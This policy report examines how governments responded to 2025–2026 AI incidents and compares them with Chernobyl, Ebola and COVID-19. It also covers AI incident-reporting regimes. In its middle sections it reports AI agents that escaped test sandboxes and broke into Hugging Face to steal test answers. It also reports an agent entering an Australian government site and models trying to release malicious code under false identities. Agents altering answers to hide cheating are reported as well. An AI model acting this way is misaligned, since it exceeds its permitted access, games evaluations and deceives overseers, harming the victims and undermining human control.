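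Even in this case, it is unclear whether the agreement caused the decline. It began in mid-2014, before the agreement, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Still, the United States had asked for something specific, and China's companies had a lot of trade to lose. Russia, by contrast, was already under heavy sanctions in 2026, and travel bans probably have little effect on GRU officers.

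Governments can still depart from this routine and respond more forcefully to a worse attack. In Michigan Public's *Russia's hybrid warfare rattles Poland and NATO* (2026), an analyst said that if an attack linked to Russia killed people, "we may be entering Article 5 territory". An attacker who takes this warning seriously has a reason to avoid killing people, but not to avoid spying or disrupting services.

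On balance, the evidence supports the critics on state hackers, at least Russian ones. This does not mean that emergency meetings would deter them better. Russian missiles landed in Poland fourteen months after NATO's consultations over the drones.

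## How did governments respond to the first serious AI incidents?

Governments handled the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 much as they handle cyberattacks. Companies and technical specialists did most of the immediate work, a few governments made statements, and no government is known to have asked for an emergency meeting. The strongest response was a Security Council briefing on 23 September 2026, which France scheduled for its month as Council president. It took place 64 days after OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) had broken into another company's systems.

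Some of these incidents were *AI-enabled attacks*, which people planned and in which AI did a substantial part of the work. Others were *loss-of-control incidents*, in which an AI system caused harm by acting outside its operators' instructions or intentions.

### Attacks that people planned

In November 2025, Anthropic, an American AI company, said that hackers had used its Claude models in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, and it estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Some security specialists doubted that estimate and complained that the company had not published the technical evidence needed to check it.

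Anthropic had noticed the campaign about two months earlier and told the authorities before the campaign became public. In December, an Anthropic employee testified before a US House committee. No government appears to have publicly endorsed the accusation against China, so the case stayed at step one of the response ladder. This was not surprising for an espionage case, since the SolarWinds campaign had not led to an emergency meeting either.

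In a far more costly incident, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that, according to Binance's own investigation, the hackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

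Specialists disagree about how much AI mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, this was a mostly ordinary theft in which the thieves exploited the victim's own AI, and it barely qualifies as an AI-enabled attack.

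The distinction probably mattered little to governments. An FBI accusation is a statement by one government, which is step two, and the United States has responded to earlier North Korean thefts the same way.

At least one reported incident was deadly. In August 2026, a Russian drone "autonomously made a targeting decision that killed three Ukrainians", according to Kentaro Toyama, a University of Michigan professor quoted in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). The article itself says only that the drone was "seemingly" using AI. President Volodymyr Zelensky warned the General Assembly the following month that AI might soon make decisions on the battlefield, but no separate meeting about the strike is known. The war, which governments were already discussing, overshadowed the incident, as it had the Viasat hack in 2022.

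### An emergency without diplomats

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes.

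TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

This was an emergency in the ordinary sense, and it belongs at step one. It closely resembled the Log4j flaw of 2021. Website owners needed a software update, which diplomacy could not provide. Governments also had nobody to accuse, because people had used AI to find the flaws so that they could be fixed.

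### Agents that broke into other systems

The best-known loss-of-control incident began on 9 July 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents got around the protections meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

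Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) reports that OpenAI described another of the models as "even more capable" and that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence.

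Twelve days after the intrusion began, the public knew which company was responsible, and the company had admitted it. Slow attribution therefore cannot explain why no emergency meeting followed.

The first negotiations took place between the two companies. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives and asked for full details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes him saying the attack "deserves an unprecedented response". OpenAI also called the incident "unprecedented" and, according to Fortune, promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

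Other cases came to light over the summer. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in Ruby. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests similar to OpenAI's. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot described Anthropic's cases in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the French journal Le Grand Continent. He wrote that models that were not supposed to have internet access entered a company's infrastructure and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

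### Australia, where the victim was a government

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It bypassed access controls and obtained non-public data, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, the day of the Security Council briefing.

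Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed a government health website. He also complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the incident (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI said it had notified Australian officials after discovering the activity and had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026). Both accounts of the timing could be true if OpenAI discovered the breach late.

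This case is the closest any loss-of-control incident has come to an attack on a state. The agent entered a government system, Prime Minister Albanese objected personally, and everyone knew which company was responsible. Australia could have gone to the Security Council even without a seat there, but Albanese complained to the company instead, which puts the case at step two.

He had little reason to do more. The data does not appear to have been very sensitive, the breach was about three months old, and the company was based in the United States, Australia's closest ally. OpenAI could also answer his questions directly, whereas a foreign government accused of hacking would probably have denied it.

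### Government responses after July

France responded most visibly to the July incident. Barrot writes in his article that he called the Security Council briefing because serious accidents had occurred with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after both companies had promised to make them safer. He considered the risk grave enough for the Council and thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident. Barrot describes Hugging Face as Franco-American, so France also had a national interest in the case.

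As a Council member, France could have requested a meeting in July. It waited until September, when it held the presidency and many foreign ministers were in New York for the General Assembly. France does not seem to have explained the delay, but the timing suggests that Barrot cared more about having ministers and chief executives attend than about meeting quickly.

The White House stated its position most clearly in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. On 22 September, President Donald Trump said that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. The administration was thus willing to exchange warnings with its main rival, but it did not want an international body to supervise American companies.

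There is no public sign that the EU or NATO held an unscheduled meeting of ministers or ambassadors about any of these incidents. The EU already had a regulatory route. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can then question them without involving foreign ministers.

Several countries also have specialist bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that test advanced models and advise governments. They can help ministers understand an incident but have no power to call an international meeting. Their work in the weeks after the July disclosure drew much less public attention than the exchanges between the companies.

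### The Security Council's earlier meetings on AI

The Council had discussed AI several times before any of these incidents became public.

| Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Formal meeting, convened by the UK | AI and international peace and security |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula, hosted by Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Hate speech and disinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | Formal meeting, convened by the US | AI and international peace and security |
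| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula, hosted by Greece with France and South Korea | Safe and inclusive AI |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate, convened by South Korea | AI and international peace and security |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing, convened by France | Risks of the most advanced AI models |
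| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Conflict resolution and rapid technological change, including AI |

No particular incident appears to have prompted any of the five UN Security Council meetings on AI from 2023 to 2025. British Foreign Secretary James Cleverly called the first one historic and spoke mainly about the technology's future (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). The December 2024 meeting covered AI's benefits and its risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024).

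The Security Council's three formal meetings on AI were each convened by the country holding the presidency. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the September 2025 debate, chaired by President Lee Jae Myung, as the "signature event" of South Korea's presidency. As with the Council's cyber meetings, the dates depended on which country held the presidency and what it cared about.

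Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already spoken to the Council in July 2023, as had Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in December 2024. Both discussed AI in general, since neither company had an incident of this kind to explain.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council's AI briefing does not fit the definition of an emergency session, although some reports called it one, including Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*. It was a scheduled meeting that dealt with several incidents and took place more than two months after the main one. France announced it in advance, and on 15 September Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) reported that the Council was expected to meet on AI the following week.

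Barrot chaired the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. Altman followed in person, while Delangue and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke by video link. The Council heard from the heads of two companies whose models had broken into other systems, and from the head of a company that one of those models had attacked.

Bengio was the most critical. He said that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, acts that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He said the companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their argument that competition left them no choice, saying they could slow down if they wanted to.

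He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei said that AI could put humanity as a whole at risk if people managed it badly. He proposed that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

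Bengio and Altman both asked for better systems for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Their requests were closely related to a problem that had become clear that summer. Governments had learned about the intrusions when companies chose to tell them, which in Australia's case was months later.

Governments disagreed mainly about who should set the rules.

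- **France** wanted countries to draw up rules together within the UN. It argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age.
- **The United Kingdom** broadly agreed. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that the companies were right to say that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's work when Britain leads that group of major economies in 2027, with the aim of a single set of global standards.
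- **The United States** opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development. He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).
- **China** supported a leading role for the UN. Ambassador Fu Cong called for better emergency response and cooperation across borders, but he also attacked exclusive technology blocs and what he called "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).
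- **Russia** said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should take place between governments and rest on consensus, Xinhua reported.

These positions partly reverse the dispute over cybersecurity, in which the United States wants the Council to do more. On AI, the United States was the most openly hostile to international control. It has the most to lose because its companies are among the leading developers and their models had caused these incidents. China risked little by offering support, since the briefing was about American models and the United States would probably have blocked any strong proposal.

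The Council does not appear to have adopted any resolution or statement. The United States could have blocked one, and Kratsios had told the Council that his government totally rejected any attempt to build a global system to control superintelligence, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Softer wording could not easily have settled a disagreement over whether there should be international control at all.

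### Where the incidents fall on the response ladder

| Incident | Date | Main government response | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign using Claude | September 2025 | Contact with the company, then a hearing in Congress | 1 |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | None known | None |
| Australian health statistics website | June 2026 | Prime minister's complaint and an investigation | 2 |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Security Council briefing | 4 |
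| Anthropic's four cases | Reported in summer 2026 | The same briefing | 4 |
| PHP flaws | October 2026 | No diplomatic response known | 1 |
| Binance theft | October 2026 | FBI accusation against North Korea | 2 |

As with the major cyberattacks, financial damage does not explain which incidents drew the stronger responses. The Binance theft cost billions and reached only step two. The July intrusion reached step four, though it did no comparable financial damage and its victim was a private company. Governments seem to have responded to what the intrusion might mean for the future, since it showed that a company could lose control of its own product.

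But the step-four ranking depends heavily on one government. If another country had held the presidency in September, the Hugging Face incident might have stayed at step one or two.

### Was the September briefing something new?

The Council meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. Company leaders answered to ambassadors and ministers for what their own systems had done, which has few if any parallels in the history of cyberattacks. Flaws in Microsoft's software helped WannaCry spread, for example, but the Council did not call in Microsoft's chief executive.

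The response was also quicker than the Council's discussion of the hacking attack on Georgia, which came 129 days after the attack. Barrot wrote that the briefing was the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was "irreversible".

However, France might well have organised an AI meeting in September 2026 even if OpenAI's agents had never left their test environment. It held the Security Council presidency that month, when world leaders gather in New York, and it had already made AI a diplomatic priority by hosting an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. South Korea had held its own high-level AI debate in the same week a year earlier, and Bengio was due to brief that one too.

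The two accounts are compatible if the July incident changed the meeting's subject and guest list more than its date. Without the incident, France would have had less reason to make loss of control the theme or to invite Delangue. If the meeting had been a response to the incident itself, ministers would have met in July or early August and discussed what governments needed to do immediately. Instead, they discussed what rules the world should eventually have, as they had at earlier meetings.

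The Council also lacks the means to follow up. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and recognisable threats. It has no regular access to technical experts on AI, and its members have not worked out when an AI risk would count as a threat to the peace. The paper adds that creating a dedicated body would take more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. It still considers the debates useful, because governments may gradually turn ideas such as "meaningful human control" into international norms by repeating them.

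Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, similarly told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI but had not been "kicked out of the car yet".

The Council returned to technology on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. Fu said that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or make conflicts worse, and he again asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing them, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The Binance theft and the PHP emergency had both happened between the September briefing and this debate, but no government is known to have asked for a meeting about either.

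## How do governments convene over accidents and epidemics, and is there an equivalent for AI?

Treaties on nuclear accidents and epidemics set out who must report an emergency and to whom. AI has only parts of such a system. Some companies must report serious incidents to regulators, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert channel. Governments have not agreed how serious an AI incident must be for ministers or ambassadors to meet.

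Accidents and epidemics are a relevant comparison because a loss-of-control incident may have no hostile state behind it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no foreign government to accuse, sanction or deter. Other countries mainly needed to know what had happened, whether it could happen to them and how to stop it, as they do after a reactor accident or a disease outbreak.

### Chernobyl, 1986

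A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, monitors at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials suspected a Soviet source and asked Moscow. The Soviet government at first denied knowing of any accident, then announced one that evening.

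No general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl explosion. G7 leaders, who were already due to meet in Tokyo, criticised its silence on 5 May and called for an agreement on reporting accidents. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, held a special session on 21 May, 25 days after the explosion and too late to count as an emergency meeting under the two-week test. The Security Council does not appear to have met over the accident.

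IAEA members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, along with a second convention on assistance. The first requires a government to notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" when an accident releases, or probably will release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each government must also name a contact point that is always available.

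The negotiators were quick partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the accident produced binding agreements that Cold War tensions had previously blocked, and that it helped to have the IAEA as a place to negotiate. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed a system of prompt notification in May. He also had little to give up, because the convention required governments to report accidents but left them in control of their reactors.

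Under the convention, the IAEA receives information and its board can then decide to meet, but no one is required to hold a meeting. In March 2011, the board held a special meeting ten days after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, so this case passes the two-week test.

### Ebola, 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO) first reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. The disease spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, and on 8 August the WHO declared a *public health emergency of international concern*, its highest level of alert at the time. An independent panel later criticised the organisation for taking so long.

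The power to declare an international health emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among almost all countries. A government must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. It must report the event if at least two of four criteria are met: the effects are serious, the event is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also ask a government to verify unofficial reports, so a government cannot stop the process simply by staying silent. The WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency after taking advice from a committee of experts.

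At the end of August 2014, the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to the UN secretary-general asking for a coordinated international response to Ebola. The United States, which held the Security Council presidency in September, called an emergency meeting for 18 September. The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which about 130 countries sponsored. In it, the Council found that the extent of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, the first time it had said this about a disease. The UN then set up a special mission to fight the outbreak.

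The UN Security Council held what diplomats called an emergency meeting on Ebola 41 days after the WHO's declaration and almost six months after the first report, when more than 2,600 people had died. Despite the delay, Resolution 2177 is the most useful precedent for an AI accident, because the Council found a threat to the peace without accusing any state or group of causing it.

### COVID-19, 2020

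Chinese health officials reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. The WHO's expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the organisation declared an emergency on 30 January.

China held the Security Council presidency in March 2020 and did not schedule a discussion of COVID-19. Members first discussed the pandemic on 9 April, in a closed video conference 70 days after the WHO declared an international emergency. They then spent almost three months negotiating a resolution that called for a pause in armed conflicts. The United States first wanted the text to mention that the virus came from China. It later objected to any reference to the WHO, which President Donald Trump accused of favouring China, while China wanted the resolution to acknowledge the organisation.

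On 1 July the Council adopted resolution 2532, which did not name the WHO. The Council called the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a weaker finding than the one it had made about Ebola, though COVID-19 had already killed about half a million people.

Other bodies met sooner. Saudi Arabia, which led the G20 that year, held an extraordinary video summit on 26 March that included both Trump and Xi Jinping. Most governments still chose their own policies, and Wilkinson and colleagues describe the overall response as improvised.

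### What made the meetings possible

An *agreed trigger* gives governments a definite date for acting on a slow or confusing event. Ebola had been spreading for months when the WHO declared an emergency, and the declaration gave governments a reason to treat it differently from the day before. A *duty to notify* lets other governments learn of an event before the harm reaches them. An *accepted technical body* lets ministers discuss what to do without first arguing about the facts.

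Nuclear accidents and epidemics now have a version of all three, but these mostly start a technical process. Neither the IAEA nor the WHO can summon the Security Council, so a government still has to want a meeting. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the affected countries asked for help and the United States used its presidency of the Council to call a meeting.

COVID-19 shows that a trigger, a duty to notify and a technical body are not enough to bring governments together quickly when a major power fears blame. The duty was in force and the WHO had declared an emergency, but the Security Council still took 70 days to discuss the pandemic. The dispute between Washington and Beijing also damaged the WHO, because each government's view of it became part of the quarrel.

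There was neither a trigger nor a duty before Chernobyl, but governments created both within months. Radiation could be measured in any country, which made denial pointless, and an established agency could host the talks. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast this with the WannaCry ransomware attack, which led to reforms in Britain but little international change. They say no international institution had jurisdiction over it or a prepared way to respond. Cyberattacks rarely bring governments together for this reason, and because victims are reluctant to ask.

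The companies with the most capable AI models are American and Chinese, so a serious loss-of-control incident would probably begin with a company in one of these rival countries. Chernobyl and COVID-19 also began in major powers, while Ebola did not. If so, the slow response to COVID-19 is a more realistic comparison than the unanimous vote on Ebola.

### Who has to report an AI incident?

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | How fast | Can it call a meeting? |
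|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Company to the European Commission | "Without undue delay", with deadlines of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code | Only of regulators |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Company to national regulators | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only of regulators |
| California's law on frontier AI | Company to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No |
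| OECD reporting framework | Nobody has a duty | No deadline | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nobody has a duty | No deadline | Only of its own specialists |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Nobody has a duty to report incidents | Yearly reports and sessions | Scheduled sessions only |
| US-China channel | Either government to the other | "Prompt", with no published deadline | No known power to do so |

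The EU has the most developed rules for reporting AI incidents. Its code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, though most major developers have accepted it. The underlying legal duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for violating it until August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

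The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so it is less clear how far the duty reaches a model that a company is still testing internally. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed postponing the main obligations on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

A panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a formal alert about a general-purpose AI model that poses a risk across the EU. The panel is the nearest European equivalent to the expert committee that advises the WHO. An alert can lead the Commission to investigate the company, but ministers would meet only if a government or the EU's foreign policy chief asked them to.

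California's law matters because several leading developers are based there. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers incidents such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. A state office could therefore learn of a serious incident before any foreign ministry does, and the law does not require it to warn other countries.

In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists 29 pieces of information that a report might include, seven of them essential, such as a description of the harm. Countries that used the same form could compare incidents and notice patterns. But reporting is voluntary, and China is not an OECD member.

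Ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in late 2025. Its members' specialists test models together and compare methods. It could become the technical body whose findings governments accept, since its members can examine models themselves. For now, it has no agreed emergency procedure, and China is not a member.

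In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions of the dialogue planned for 2026 and 2027. The panel's 40 members are to provide "independent insights" into AI's opportunities and risks (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Because every UN member can take part, the panel's reports may reach governments that do not trust American or European institutes. But the panel works like a climate panel, which summarises research over months, rather than an outbreak committee, which meets within days. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that many of the discussions in 2025 were still about terminology and identifying concerns.

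Under the nuclear and health rules, a government has to report a reactor accident or an outbreak, and other governments can hold it responsible if it does not. With AI, companies hold most of the information, and their own governments may know little more than the public. A full equivalent of the 1986 convention would therefore need companies to tell their governments and governments to tell one another.

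### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US-China channel could supply part of the second link. Trump and Xi agreed to it at the White House in September 2026. The US fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government used almost the same wording but wrote "AI".

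Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail before the leaders met again in November. The two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, for example, a warning through this channel could keep Chinese officials from mistaking the intrusion for an attack by the US government.

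The public knows much less about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the November meeting that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. There was also no public definition of a serious incident. The text of the 1986 convention settled who would staff its channel and what would follow an alert, and it at least described the kind of accident that governments must report.

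Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent later stressed another agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government is publicly known to have used the incident channel.

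A communication channel between governments is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis begins. Regular conversations about small incidents would let officials learn whom to call and how far to trust what they are told.

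The 1986 convention requires a government to warn every country at risk, but the two powers have promised to warn only each other. Even if their channel worked, a third country whose hospitals were in danger might get no warning from either.

### Proposals for a trigger

Several proposals would link AI incidents to predetermined responses. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write down the conditions for action before a crisis. They recommend drafting treaties that negotiators could adopt quickly and giving formal crisis powers to national AI institutes, which now mostly advise. They also want companies and governments to prepare technical measures, such as ways to shut down a model.

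Banking regulation shows how an automatic trigger can work. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008, regulators began scoring the largest banks. A bank whose score passes a threshold must hold more capital and accept closer supervision, with no new political decision needed. An AI trigger could similarly depend on measurable facts, such as whether a model has spread copies of itself beyond its developer's control or disrupted essential services in two countries. This would avoid the kind of hesitation that delayed the WHO's response to Ebola in 2014, though a fixed list could miss an unforeseen type of incident.

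In 2024, the OECD distinguished between AI incidents, serious AI incidents, and "AI disasters" that may exceed a society's capacity to cope. Governments could use one of these levels as the trigger for a meeting, but none has publicly proposed doing so.

For the Security Council, the most detailed advice is in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, the paper subtitled *Aware but Unwired*. It identifies five gaps:

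- The Council has no structured access to technical experts on AI risks.
- Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
- Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- Members have not worked out when AI could create a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter.
- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

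The lack of experts matters most for an emergency meeting. After an outbreak, the Council can hear from the WHO. After an AI incident, it might have to rely on the company responsible, as it partly did in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive briefed members. The paper recommends recurring briefings on AI. Slovenia suggested the same during the Council's AI debate in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center. Such briefings would let members get to know some experts before an incident.

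The paper also advises members to clarify how AI relates to Article 39. Calling a meeting doesn't require an Article 39 finding, so this would not make meetings easier to call. It could still encourage a hesitant government to ask for one, and it would matter if the Council wanted to order states, including companies' home governments, to act. Members could start from Resolution 2177 and agree that an AI incident qualifies under Article 39 when its scale exceeds what the affected countries can handle, whether or not anyone intended it.

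According to the Stimson Center, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) committed in a statement on 31 December 2025 to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work. They took no position on how the world should govern AI.

The United Kingdom is working through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported that he wants leaders to agree on safeguards before their summit in Manchester. The government is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law despite pressure from members of parliament, according to Business Quarter's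 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The plan's details are not yet public. In a written parliamentary answer on 27 November 2026, Chris Elmore said on behalf of the Foreign Office that the government would set out its priorities after the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The G20 has two advantages over the Council: it includes the United States and China, and its leaders have held unscheduled summits, including one on COVID-19. As president in 2027, the United Kingdom could invite them to meet after a serious AI incident even if they had not agreed on the compact. Attendance would be voluntary, and any joint text would need consensus. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the United Kingdom needs the support of both the United States and China to secure safeguards against losing control of AI.

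### New institutions and the American objection

Some people want a new body instead. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres was open to the idea. Such an agency could send inspectors to establish the facts after an accident, and it would have a standing board that could meet to respond.

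The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because inspectors can count uranium and visit reactors, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them, and outsiders cannot easily tell what a company is training. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to confidential models, and that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. The NYU Center on International Cooperation would rather adapt the Security Council's existing tools than create a new body. It says the main obstacle is the Council's lack of political will to adapt them.

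The US government also objects on principle. At the UN Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios said that the United States rejected every attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI, as Klare reports. He argued that AI's benefits would come from free citizens and cooperation between sovereign nations, and that bureaucratic management would get in the way. Less than a year earlier, under President Joe Biden, the United States had convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI and taken a different tone, according to the Stimson Center.

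The administration also makes a security argument. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. On this view, international limits could make the world less safe if they slowed American companies more than Chinese ones, and China might not comply.

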